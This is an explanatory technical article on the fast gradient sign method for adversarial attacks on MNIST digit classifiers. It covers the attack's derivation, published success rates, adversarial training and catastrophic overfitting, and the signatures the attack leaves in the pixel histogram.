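# The fast gradient sign method and the pixel-level signatures it leaves on MNIST digits

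## MNIST digits, classifiers and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image to make a classifier mislabel it. It moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, choosing for each pixel the direction that raises the classifier's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method at Google in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and tried it on datasets including MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

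MNIST digits are unusual images because most of their pixels are exactly black and many of the rest are nearly white. Raising or lowering pixel values by a fixed amount therefore leaves patterns that a simple count can detect. Such a pattern is called a signature if it is measurable in pixel values or positions and shows how an image was produced.

### Where the digits come from

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a single digit from 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, took the handwriting from scans that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected, half of it written by Census Bureau employees and half by high-school students. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in total, and each pixel has one of 256 grey levels, from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. Experimenters usually divide by 255 so that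 intensities run from 0 to 1, and they tend to display the digits as white ink on black, so 0 is black and 1 is white.

The NIST scans contained only black and white pixels. LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, keeping its proportions. Stroke edges covered only part of some of the new, larger pixels, and those pixels became grey (anti-aliasing). They then positioned each digit so that the centre of mass of its ink lay at the centre of a 28 by 28 field.

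The inner box is 20 by 20 pixels according to both the dataset makers' own page and the 1994 account reprinted in *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), though some later descriptions give 24 by 24. Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of the dataset is stronger evidence for the smaller size. Because the exact processing steps had been lost, they rebuilt the digits from the NIST originals and adjusted their procedure until the copies matched. In three quarters of the training digits, no pixel was off by more than 1 grey level out of 255, and no digit had a pixel off by more than 3, after correcting for a few images that had shifted by a whole pixel. A procedure with the wrong box size could hardly have matched so closely.

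Their reconstruction also explains the grey pixels. They found a resampling routine in an old code library. It computes the exact overlap between the input pixels and each output pixel, so a pixel's grey level is roughly the fraction of its area that ink covers. That fraction is one inside a stroke, between zero and one along its edge, and zero everywhere else.

Centring a 20-by-20-pixel box in a 28-by-28 image leaves a margin of 4 pixels on each side, so 384 of the 784 pixels lie outside the box. Some digits extend into this margin because the makers of MNIST centred them by mass. A 7, for example, has much of its ink in the top bar, so its centre of mass is high, and centring moves the whole figure down until its foot may enter the lower margin. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that only 65 pixels are 0 in all 70,000 images, so most of the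 pixels outside the box are nonzero in at least one image. A border pixel is therefore a pixel near the image edge that is 0 in nearly every clean digit.

### The histogram of a clean digit

The pixel histogram is the distribution of intensity values over all pixels, ignoring position. For clean MNIST it has one very tall peak, or mode, at exactly 0. A pixel with a clean value of exactly 0 is a background pixel. The usual figure for the share of background pixels is about 81%, and two papers support it. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) gives an average of 150 non-zero pixels per image, which leaves 634 at zero, or 80.9%. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) gives 81.3% for images with every pixel reduced to 0 or 1, with a range of 75.1% to 90% across the digits. Its text defines the measure as the share of ink, but figures this high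 can only be the share of background.

The second mode, near 1, is much smaller and a little blurred. It comes from the insides of strokes. Yadav and Bottou traced faint periodic ripples inside thick strokes to a slight defect in the original resampling code. They also found that MNIST has fewer pixels at 255 and substantially more at 128 than their own reconstruction, and they could think of no simple cause for the difference.

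The greys from the stroke edges lie between the two modes, and the mean intensity gives a rough idea of how common they are. *Fast and Accurate Sparse Coding of Visual Stimuli* (2017) reports a mean of 0.13 for MNIST. If the 19% of pixels that carry ink account for all of that, the average ink pixel has an intensity of about 0.68, whereas it would be 1 if there were no greys. Greys are therefore fairly common among the ink pixels, but they are a small part of the whole image and spread over some 250 levels, so the histogram stays low between its peaks.

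The spread of the pixel values also suggests that the images are nearly binary. For 5,000 digits of 784 pixels each, *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) lists a median of 0, a mean of 33.6 and a standard deviation of 78.9 on the 0 to 255 scale. With that mean, the standard deviation can be at most 86.2, which would require every pixel to be exactly 0 or exactly 255. The measured value is within about a tenth of that limit. Goodfellow and colleagues call the images "essentially binary", with each pixel roughly encoding ink or no ink, which seems a fair summary.

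### Classifiers, loss and the input gradient

An MNIST classifier takes the 784 pixel intensities of an image and returns ten numbers, one per digit, which can be read as probabilities. Its answer is the digit with the highest number. Most of the classifiers that people attack are neural networks. *Random Projection in Deep Neural Networks* (Wójcik, 2018) describes the basic design, the multilayer perceptron, in which each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and so on to the output.

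The loss measures how wrong the classifier is on one image with a known label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct digit. If the image shows a 3, the loss is about 0.11 when the classifier gives "3" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when it gives "3" a probability of 0.1.

Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over the training images. The training program computes the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, using the chain rule to work backward through the layers from the output. This procedure is called backpropagation. The program then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

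Nothing in this calculation is peculiar to weights. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, treat the pixels as the adjustable quantities, and use the same procedure to ask how the loss changes with each pixel. The answer is the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

Here *J* is the loss, *θ* the weights, *x* the image and *y* its correct label. For an MNIST digit, the input gradient is 784 numbers, one per pixel. If one of them is 0.8, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.008, and lowering it by 0.01 lowers the loss by about as much. This estimate gets worse for larger changes because the gradient changes as the image changes. FGSM keeps only the signs of the 784 numbers.

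A black pixel can have a nonzero gradient. The gradient measures how the loss would change if the pixel changed, and a little ink in an empty part of the image may well push the classifier towards another digit. An attack that follows the gradient can therefore increase the loss by altering the background as well as the strokes.

### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues discovered such examples for neural networks, in work that Goodfellow and colleagues date to 2014. They found that state-of-the-art networks misclassified images that differed only slightly from ones the networks had classified correctly. Other networks often misclassified the same altered images, even when they had a different design or different training data.

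"Slightly" needs a measure. Let *r* be the perturbation, that is, the altered image minus the clean one, pixel by pixel. Two measures are in common use. The max norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i| \qquad\qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

Take an image of three pixels with clean values (0, 0.6, 1) and two ways of altering it.

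| Altered image | Perturbation | Max norm | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | (+0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.10 | √0.03 ≈ 0.17 |
| (0, 0.45, 1) | (0, −0.15, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 |

If every pixel of an MNIST digit changes by 0.25, the max norm of the change is 0.25, but the Euclidean distance is 0.25 × √784 = 7. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 on both measures. The first change is therefore smaller by the max norm, and the second is smaller by Euclidean distance. When every pixel changes by the same amount, the gap between the two measures widens with the number of pixels. A limit on the max norm lets an attacker change every pixel by up to that limit, whereas under a limit on Euclidean distance, changing more pixels leaves less room to change each one.

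Researchers allow large perturbations on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used a step of 0.25, which is about 64 of the 255 grey levels. In their demonstration on a photograph, the step was 0.007, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. They justified the larger step by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, meaning only ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate changes of up to 0.25 in either direction, and that people can read such images without difficulty. A perturbation that leaves a digit readable may still be noticeable, though, because a viewer who recognizes a 3 may also see that the background has changed.

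### Detectors and the attackers they face

A detector can help defend a classifier without changing it. It is a procedure that labels an input, or a set of inputs, as clean or adversarial. Typically it computes a score for each image and flags those that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. A detector that flags 900 out of 1,000 adversarial images and 50 out of 1,000 clean ones has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

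Whether those figures are good enough depends on how rare attacks are. If 100 of 100,000 inputs were adversarial, the same detector would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be correct.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing one threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Suppose three clean images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three adversarial images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing.

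A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless. If 5% of clean images score above every adversarial image and the other 95% score below every one, the AUROC is 95%. But any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags at least 5% of clean images, so if the application can tolerate only 1%, the detector catches no attacks.

The result also depends on what the attacker knows about the classifier. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker has complete access to the model and its weights, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Plain FGSM needs the input gradient, so it requires white-box access to some classifier. This need not be the classifier under attack, because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another.

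Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows about the detector and takes it into account. An attacker who ignores the detector tries only to raise the classifier's loss, and any traces left in the image are accidental. A detector-aware attacker might instead search for a change that fools the classifier and also keeps the detector's score below its threshold. For example, if the detector only checked for ink in the corners of the image, such an attacker could leave the corners unchanged.

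Defences that look strong against attackers who ignore them have often done badly against attackers who take them into account. Wiyatno and colleagues report that defensive distillation, for a time the leading way of making networks harder to fool, was broken within a year by an attack from Carlini and Wagner. Several defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 were broken shortly after the acceptance decisions. Most of these defences tried to harden the classifier rather than detect attacks, but the same reasoning applies to detectors. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the plain attack if nothing works better, so the detection rate against attackers who ignore the detector is at best an upper bound on the rate against attackers who don't.

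## How the fast gradient sign method computes a perturbation

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε wants the change that raises the classifier's loss the most. Finding it exactly is hard, because a neural network's loss is a complicated function of all 784 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with a linear approximation, for which the best change has a simple formula.

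### Deriving the formula

Write *g* for the input gradient at the clean image *x*, and *η* for the perturbation. For small changes, the loss is roughly its old value plus each pixel's gradient times that pixel's change:

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \eta_i$$

The attacker can affect only the sum, and has to make it as large as possible while keeping every $|\eta_i|$ at or below ε. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so the choice for one pixel does not restrict the choice for any other. The most that pixel *i* can contribute is $\epsilon |g_i|$, and it does so if it moves up by ε where its gradient is positive and down by ε where its gradient is negative. Doing this for every pixel gives the fast gradient sign method:

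$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients.

If five pixels have gradients 0.8, −0.02, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, and ε is 0.25, FGSM moves them by +0.25, −0.25, +0.25, −0.25 and +0.25. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.25 × 1.62 = 0.405. For a perturbation proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is also 0.25, the predicted rise is only 0.28, because pixels with smaller gradients move less.

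The sign is the right choice only for a max-norm limit. Under a limit on Euclidean distance, which applies to all the pixel changes combined, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) analyses that version. The formula in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) also lacks the sign, probably by mistake, since the accompanying text describes FGSM.

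Because FGSM discards the gradient's size, it changes a pixel that hardly matters to the classifier as much as one that matters a great deal. In the example, the first pixel contributes 0.2 to the predicted rise and the second only 0.005, yet both change by 0.25. Under a max-norm limit, changing the second pixel this much doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the first. The resulting perturbation is very regular because, before clipping, every pixel changes by exactly ε, except those whose gradient is exactly 0, which don't change.

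### The algorithm

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, attacks an MNIST classifier in seven steps:

1. Run the image through the classifier to get its output for each digit (the forward pass).
2. Compute the loss from that output and the correct label.
3. Use backpropagation to compute the input gradient (the backward pass).
4. Replace each of the 784 gradients with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
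5. Multiply by ε.
6. Add the result to the image.
7. Clip: set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

With the five gradients from above and some typical MNIST values for the clean pixels, the last four steps give:

| Clean value | Gradient | Step | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
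| 1 | −0.4 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

Clipping cancels the changes to the second and fifth pixels, which reduces the predicted increase in the loss from 0.405 to 0.375. It also determines which new values appear in the pixel histogram. The original formula does not include clipping, and Papernot and colleagues make it optional in their library.

The whole attack takes one forward and one backward pass, which is why it is fast.

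The scale of the pixels matters when comparing values of ε. Inkawhich's tutorial rescales the images before passing them to the network, subtracting 0.1307 from each pixel and dividing the result by 0.3081. His program computes the gradient for the rescaled pixels but adds the step to the original ones. This doesn't affect the step, because the method uses only the gradient's sign, which doesn't change when the pixels are divided by a positive number. Adding a step of 0.25 to the rescaled pixels instead would change the original pixels by only 0.077 on the 0 to 1 scale.

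So far the attacker has wanted any wrong answer. To get a particular wrong digit *t*, the attacker computes the loss as if *t* were the correct label and moves the pixels so as to lower it:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues tried something similar on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from random noise and took one step along the gradient of the chosen class's probability. The network classified the result as the chosen class in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. Starting from noise is easier than starting from a real image, which already contains strong evidence for another class.

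### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a small step can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the products to get a score, $w \cdot x$. Its gradient is the weight vector, up to a positive or negative factor, so FGSM can change the score by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* the average absolute weight. For an MNIST image with ε = 0.25 and *m* = 0.05, the change is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two digits, that multiplies the odds by about 18,000.

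Random noise of the same size changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the effects on the score mostly cancel. The average change is zero, and if every weight has an absolute value of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.25 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.35. The FGSM change is 28 times this standard deviation. The ratio is √*n* for an image with *n* pixels, so it grows with the size of the image even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

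Clipping reduces FGSM's effect on the score by 40% to 50% on MNIST, assuming that the weights are all of equal size and that FGSM pushes half of the pixels down. About 634 of the 784 pixels are background and cannot go below 0, so the 317 that FGSM pushes down don't change. If the other 150 pixels were all fully white, the half that FGSM pushes up couldn't change either, and the change in the score would fall from 9.8 to 4.9. If those 150 were all mid-grey, they would keep their full step, and the change in the score would be about 5.8. Real digits lie between these two cases.

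Following the sign is still the best strategy for a linear score after clipping, because each pixel has its own lowest and highest permitted value and clipped FGSM moves it to whichever helps the attacker more. Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, describes this geometrically. The possible images fill a 784-dimensional cube, nearly binary digits lie close to its corners, and FGSM moves them along its faces away from their starting corners.

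For logistic regression, which separates two classes with a single linear score, the linear approximation gives the worst perturbation exactly. The classifier is right when $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive, where *y* is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and *b* is a constant. Without clipping, FGSM lowers this margin by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ for every image, so the classifier gets an image wrong whenever its original margin was smaller than that. FGSM also adds the same pattern of pluses and minuses to every image of one class and the reverse pattern to every image of the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits with ε = 0.25. They noted that the pattern doesn't look related to 3s and 7s to a person.

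### How often the attack works on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked several kinds of classifier with the same step of 0.25. Confidence here means the average probability that each classifier gave to its wrong answers.

| Classifier | Error on FGSM images | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax (one linear score per digit) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MP-DBM (a generative model of the digits) | 97.5% | not given |
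| Twelve maxout networks combined | 91.1% | not given |
| One maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A maxout network is a neural network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. It made fewer errors than the softmax classifier but assigned much higher confidence to them. Combining twelve such networks did not help, even though each started training from different random weights. When the attacker computed the perturbation for only one of the twelve, the combination still misclassified 87.9% of the perturbed images.

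The RBF network is the exception because its units respond only to images near stored templates, so its confidence drops when an image moves away from those templates. It still misclassified more than half of the FGSM images, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average of 60.6% on clean test digits.

Results at one value of ε hide how sharply success depends on it. Inkawhich attacked a small convolutional network, which scans the image with small learned filters, at a range of step sizes:

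| ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 77.9% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 16.5% |

At an epsilon of 0.25, the error rate is 67.5%, compared with 89.4% for the maxout network, so the original figures don't apply to every classifier. In the tutorial, Inkawhich writes that accuracy reaches chance level between 0.25 and 0.30, but chance is 10% for ten digits, and the lowest accuracy in the results is 16.5%. Inkawhich judged that the perturbations start to become evident at 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.30, though people can still read the digits.

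Roos trained 30 networks of almost the same design as Inkawhich's and took 1,000 correctly classified test digits for each. For every digit, he computed the gradient signs once and then searched for the smallest ε that caused an error, to within 0.001. The distribution of the 30,000 values peaks near 0.2, and more than 80% are below 0.4. This fits the other experiment, in which accuracy falls fastest between 0.15 and 0.25.

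An attack with a fixed step of 0.25 is therefore larger than necessary for many digits and too small for many others. At the smallest successful step, the classifier has low confidence in the wrong digit, often giving it a probability near 0.5. In Roos's examples, increasing that step by half often raised the probability to 0.9 or more. For some digits, however, the classifier was wrong at one step size and right again at a larger one, which could not happen with a two-class linear classifier and no clipping.

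### The linear explanation and its test

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that adversarial examples exist because neural networks are too linear. They argued that designers choose nearly linear components because these are easy to train, and that many small changes then add up as in the calculation above. Earlier explanations had instead blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

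Two further results support the linear account. As ε varied for an image of a 4, the maxout network's scores for the ten digits changed along nearly straight segments, and its answers stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. The linear account would also explain why one perturbation fools several classifiers. If they all learn something like the same linear classifier, they should make the same mistakes. Among images that both a maxout network and a softmax classifier got wrong, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

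Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one linear formula within each region of the input space and switch to another in the next. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every point where the formula changes along a straight line between two images. If an image and its FGSM counterpart lay in the same region, ExactLine would find no such points between them.

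They found that lines in the FGSM direction crossed many of the network's linear pieces. They also compared these lines with lines of the same length in random directions. For ordinarily trained networks on one of their two datasets, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces as a random line. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines crossed no more pieces than a random line.

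The number of linear pieces is weak evidence by itself, since a thousand pieces with almost the same slope make an almost straight line. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore also measured how much the gradient along the FGSM step differed from the gradient at the clean image, and found an average error above 250%. This is much stronger evidence that the linear approximation is poor over that distance. They concluded that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false.

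But FGSM needs less than that assumption. It uses only the signs of the gradient, and it works if the loss is high enough at the end of the step. If the gradient grew to three and a half times its original length without changing direction, it would be off by 250%, but every sign would still be correct. Montanari and Wu give some theoretical support for a weaker form of linearity. They proved that for networks with random weights, one small step along the plain gradient reverses the output with a probability that approaches one as the input gets larger. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only in the direction of the step. But it covers untrained networks and Euclidean distance, so it does not establish the same result for FGSM on a trained MNIST classifier.

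Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in the input, so the more robust networks were more linear. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are too linear. The formula εmn may explain it, since the harm depends on how steep the function is, and a linear function with small weights is hard to attack. Linearity makes the worst perturbation easy to find but doesn't necessarily make the network vulnerable.

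Roos proposed a different cause. An ordinary MNIST classifier must assign every possible image to one of the ten digits, so each digit's region includes vast numbers of images that look like nothing. He trained networks with an eleventh class, "none of these", using random noise, digits cut into shuffled tiles, and averages of two different digits as examples. The best of these networks misclassified almost none of the FGSM images, but they put nearly all images with ε above 0.1 in the eleventh class, including many that people read easily. He computed the perturbations on ordinary networks, so the result doesn't show how the new networks would handle perturbations computed from their own gradients.

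### Training on FGSM images

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples, but finding each example required a slow search. FGSM made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of two losses, one for the clean image and one for its FGSM version:

$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} J(\theta, x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)), y)$$

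The program recomputes the FGSM images throughout training, so they are always aimed at the current weights.

With ε = 0.25, this adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the FGSM images computed for the original network. Adversarial training also reduced a large maxout network's error on clean digits from 1.14% to an average of 0.78%. When the trained network did misclassify an FGSM image, its confidence was still 81.4% on average.

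Training on random noise was a poor substitute for training on FGSM images. The same researchers trained one network on images in which each pixel had moved up or down by ε at random, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. A second network, trained with each pixel's change drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε, misclassified 90.4%. Random noise seldom lines up with the weights, so few of the training images are difficult for the network.

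The test that showed the error rate falling to 17.9% used the same one-step attack as the training, so it could not show whether the network resisted perturbations that FGSM does not produce. In 2014 the result still looked like progress.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Later researchers tested such networks with iterative attacks, which take many small gradient steps within the same max-norm limit, and found that one-step training can fail suddenly. The network keeps resisting FGSM, but its resistance to iterative attacks drops to almost nothing. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The measurements below come from colour photographs, mainly CIFAR-10, rather than MNIST.

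Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on FGSM images with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. The network's accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training images. When Pan repeated the training and saved the weights more often, most of the collapse took place within 100 small batches. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% over that stretch, and nothing in an ordinary training log would have looked wrong.

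This can happen because FGSM assumes that the gradient at the clean image still points uphill a distance ε away. Training is meant to make FGSM fail by keeping the loss low everywhere within the limit, but it can also do so by bending the loss so that it rises close to the image and falls again where the FGSM step lands. An iterative attack recomputes the gradient along the way and can stop at the high point. In Pan's network, the cosine between the one-step and ten-step directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00 during the collapse, so the FGSM direction ended up perpendicular to the direction that worked.

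Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that it is preceded by a few abnormal training images, whose loss falls after a step that should have raised it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to react to a planted trigger pattern. Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. Moving from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed that loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. These accounts describe different parts of the process, and more than one could be right.

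According to *SORA* (2026), Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that starting FGSM from a randomly shifted image can prevent the collapse. Pan's remedy modifies the training loss and resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. None of Pan's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, though Pan notes that this result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%.

One-step training can now match slower methods on standard tests. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty training methods under the same conditions, using AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training kept 37.3% accuracy under attack. The best one-step methods reached about 50%, similar to the 50.5% of the best multi-step method, in less than half the training time. Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against a ten-step attack on held-out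 images, so the 37.3% describes plain FGSM training before any collapse. FGSM training with only random starts added averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. They took this spread as a sign that some runs were still prone to collapse.

FGSM is therefore still used in training and as a baseline attack, but it is a poor test of robustness. Although a successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, a failed one rules out only one of the 2⁷⁸⁴ ways of moving every MNIST pixel up or down by ε, and none of the smaller changes. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) calls the single step inadequate for finding effective attack points, and Papernot and colleagues warned that high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Even a few more steps may not be enough. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step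 attack rose to 86%, while the ten-step attack defeated the network. Pan and Yao leave FGSM out of their robustness tests.

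## How the fixed step moves the peaks of the pixel histogram

FGSM changes each pixel by +ε, −ε or 0, regardless of its original value. Because the pixel histogram ignores position, the new histogram depends only on how many pixels of each clean value go up, go down or stay the same. The formulas and worked numbers below come from counting pixels this way, not from a published paper, unless the text names a source.

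### The shifted-copies formula

Let *h*(*v*) be the share of pixels with clean value *v*. Let $p_+$, $p_-$ and $p_0$ be the shares of pixels whose gradient is positive, negative and exactly 0. Suppose for now that the sign of a pixel's gradient has nothing to do with the pixel's value. A pixel can end up at *v* in three ways: it started at *v* − ε and went up, it started at *v* + ε and went down, or it started at *v* and stayed. Before clipping, the new histogram is therefore

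$$h'(v) = p_+\,h(v-\epsilon) + p_-\,h(v+\epsilon) + p_0\,h(v)$$

The histogram after the step is a weighted sum of three copies of the original histogram, one shifted right by ε, one shifted left by ε and one unshifted.

In practice the signs probably do depend on the values. An attack on a 3 may gain more by removing ink from the strokes than by adding to them, in which case white pixels would go down more often than up. To allow for this, let $p_+(u)$ be the share of pixels with clean value *u* that go up, and define $p_-(u)$ and $p_0(u)$ in the same way:

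$$h'(v) = p_+(v-\epsilon)\,h(v-\epsilon) + p_-(v+\epsilon)\,h(v+\epsilon) + p_0(v)\,h(v)$$

This version is exact for any image or set of images. The dependence on pixel value changes the heights of the peaks but not their positions, which depend only on ε.

Take five pixels and ε = 0.25:

| Clean value | Sign | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | − | −0.25 | 0 |
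| 0.5 | + | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | − | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | + | 1.25 | 1 |

Two of the five pixels end up at 0.75, a share of 0.4. The exact formula gives this share as 1 × 0.2 for the grey pixel plus 0.5 × 0.4 for the white ones. The simpler formula uses the overall shares of 0.6 up and 0.4 down and gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28. This result is too low because the only grey pixel went up, whereas the simpler formula applies the 0.6 share to pixels at every value.

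### The peaks with and without clipping

Clean MNIST has a tall peak at 0 and a small one near 1. Without clipping, the peak at 0 splits into peaks at −ε and +ε, and the peak near 1 splits into peaks near 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Clipping then adds the shares outside the range to those at 0 and 1:

$$h_c(0) = \sum_{u \le 0} h'(u) \qquad\qquad h_c(1) = \sum_{u \ge 1} h'(u)$$

Between 0 and 1 the histogram doesn't change. The peaks after clipping are therefore at 0, ε, 1 − ε and 1.

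A rough model of MNIST shows how large these peaks are. Let 81% of the pixels be exactly 0, let 7% be exactly 1, and spread the other 12% evenly over the greys between. This gives a mean of 0.13 and a standard deviation of 0.305, close to the 0.1307 and 0.3081 in Inkawhich's tutorial. If FGSM with ε = 0.25 pushes half of the pixels at each value up and half down, the shares are:

| Pixel value | Clean | FGSM without clipping | FGSM with clipping |
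|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | – | 40.5% | – |
| 0 | 81% | – | 42% |
| 0.25 | – | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| 0.75 | – | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 7% | – | 5% |
| 1.25 | – | 3.5% | – |
| Spread over other values | 12% | 12% | 9% |

Without clipping, nearly half of the pixels have values that no real image can contain, so checking the smallest and largest values would expose the attack. With clipping, all values are valid, but about half of the background turns a uniform dark grey. The peak at 0 is slightly more than half its original height because clipping also turns some dark grey pixels black.

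Clipping also brightens the image. The upward and downward steps would otherwise cancel, leaving the mean pixel value at 0.13. Clipping prevents background pixels from going down but still lets half of them go up, which raises the mean to 0.22.

A published measurement supports the assumption that FGSM pushes up about half of the background pixels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, attacked 100 MNIST digits with FGSM and found that 56% of the pixels changed. The model also predicts 56%, with 40.5% from the background, 3.5% from white pixels that go down and 12% from the greys. The match is this close partly by luck, because many real stroke pixels are a level or two short of full white and still change slightly when pushed up. If every ink pixel changed, the background supplied the other 37 percentage points, which means about 46% of it went up.

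Their average Euclidean distance gives a similar estimate. It was 5.9, and the largest change to any pixel was 0.302. The model predicts a distance of 6.2 for a step of that size. The two distances agree if about 44% of the background pixels increased in value. Both estimates come from one network and few images, but they suggest that the true share is a little below half.

The same researchers found that FGSM changed 99.7% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs, where few pixels are at either limit. This suggests that clipping is the main reason so many MNIST pixels stay the same, although the CIFAR-10 network had a different design.

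Clipping also gives the perturbation the shape of the digit. Background pixels can only get brighter and fully white pixels can only get darker, so subtracting the clean image from the altered one leaves a rough negative of the digit. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes this effect for a photograph of a lemon under an iterative attack. The clipped perturbation matched the lemon's colours and contours more closely than the unclipped one did. The researchers left their images unclipped because they considered this resemblance artificial.

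### Reading ε from the histogram

After clipping, the tallest peak apart from the one at 0 is normally at ε. The most common pixel value, excluding those at and near 0 and 1, therefore gives an estimate of ε. In the model, 40.5% of the pixels have that value. Each grey level in the clean digits accounts for about 0.05% of the pixels on average, so the peak at ε is about 850 times as tall. *TequilaGAN* (Valle, Cai and Doshi, 2018) also found that the shift is easy to see in actual FGSM digits.

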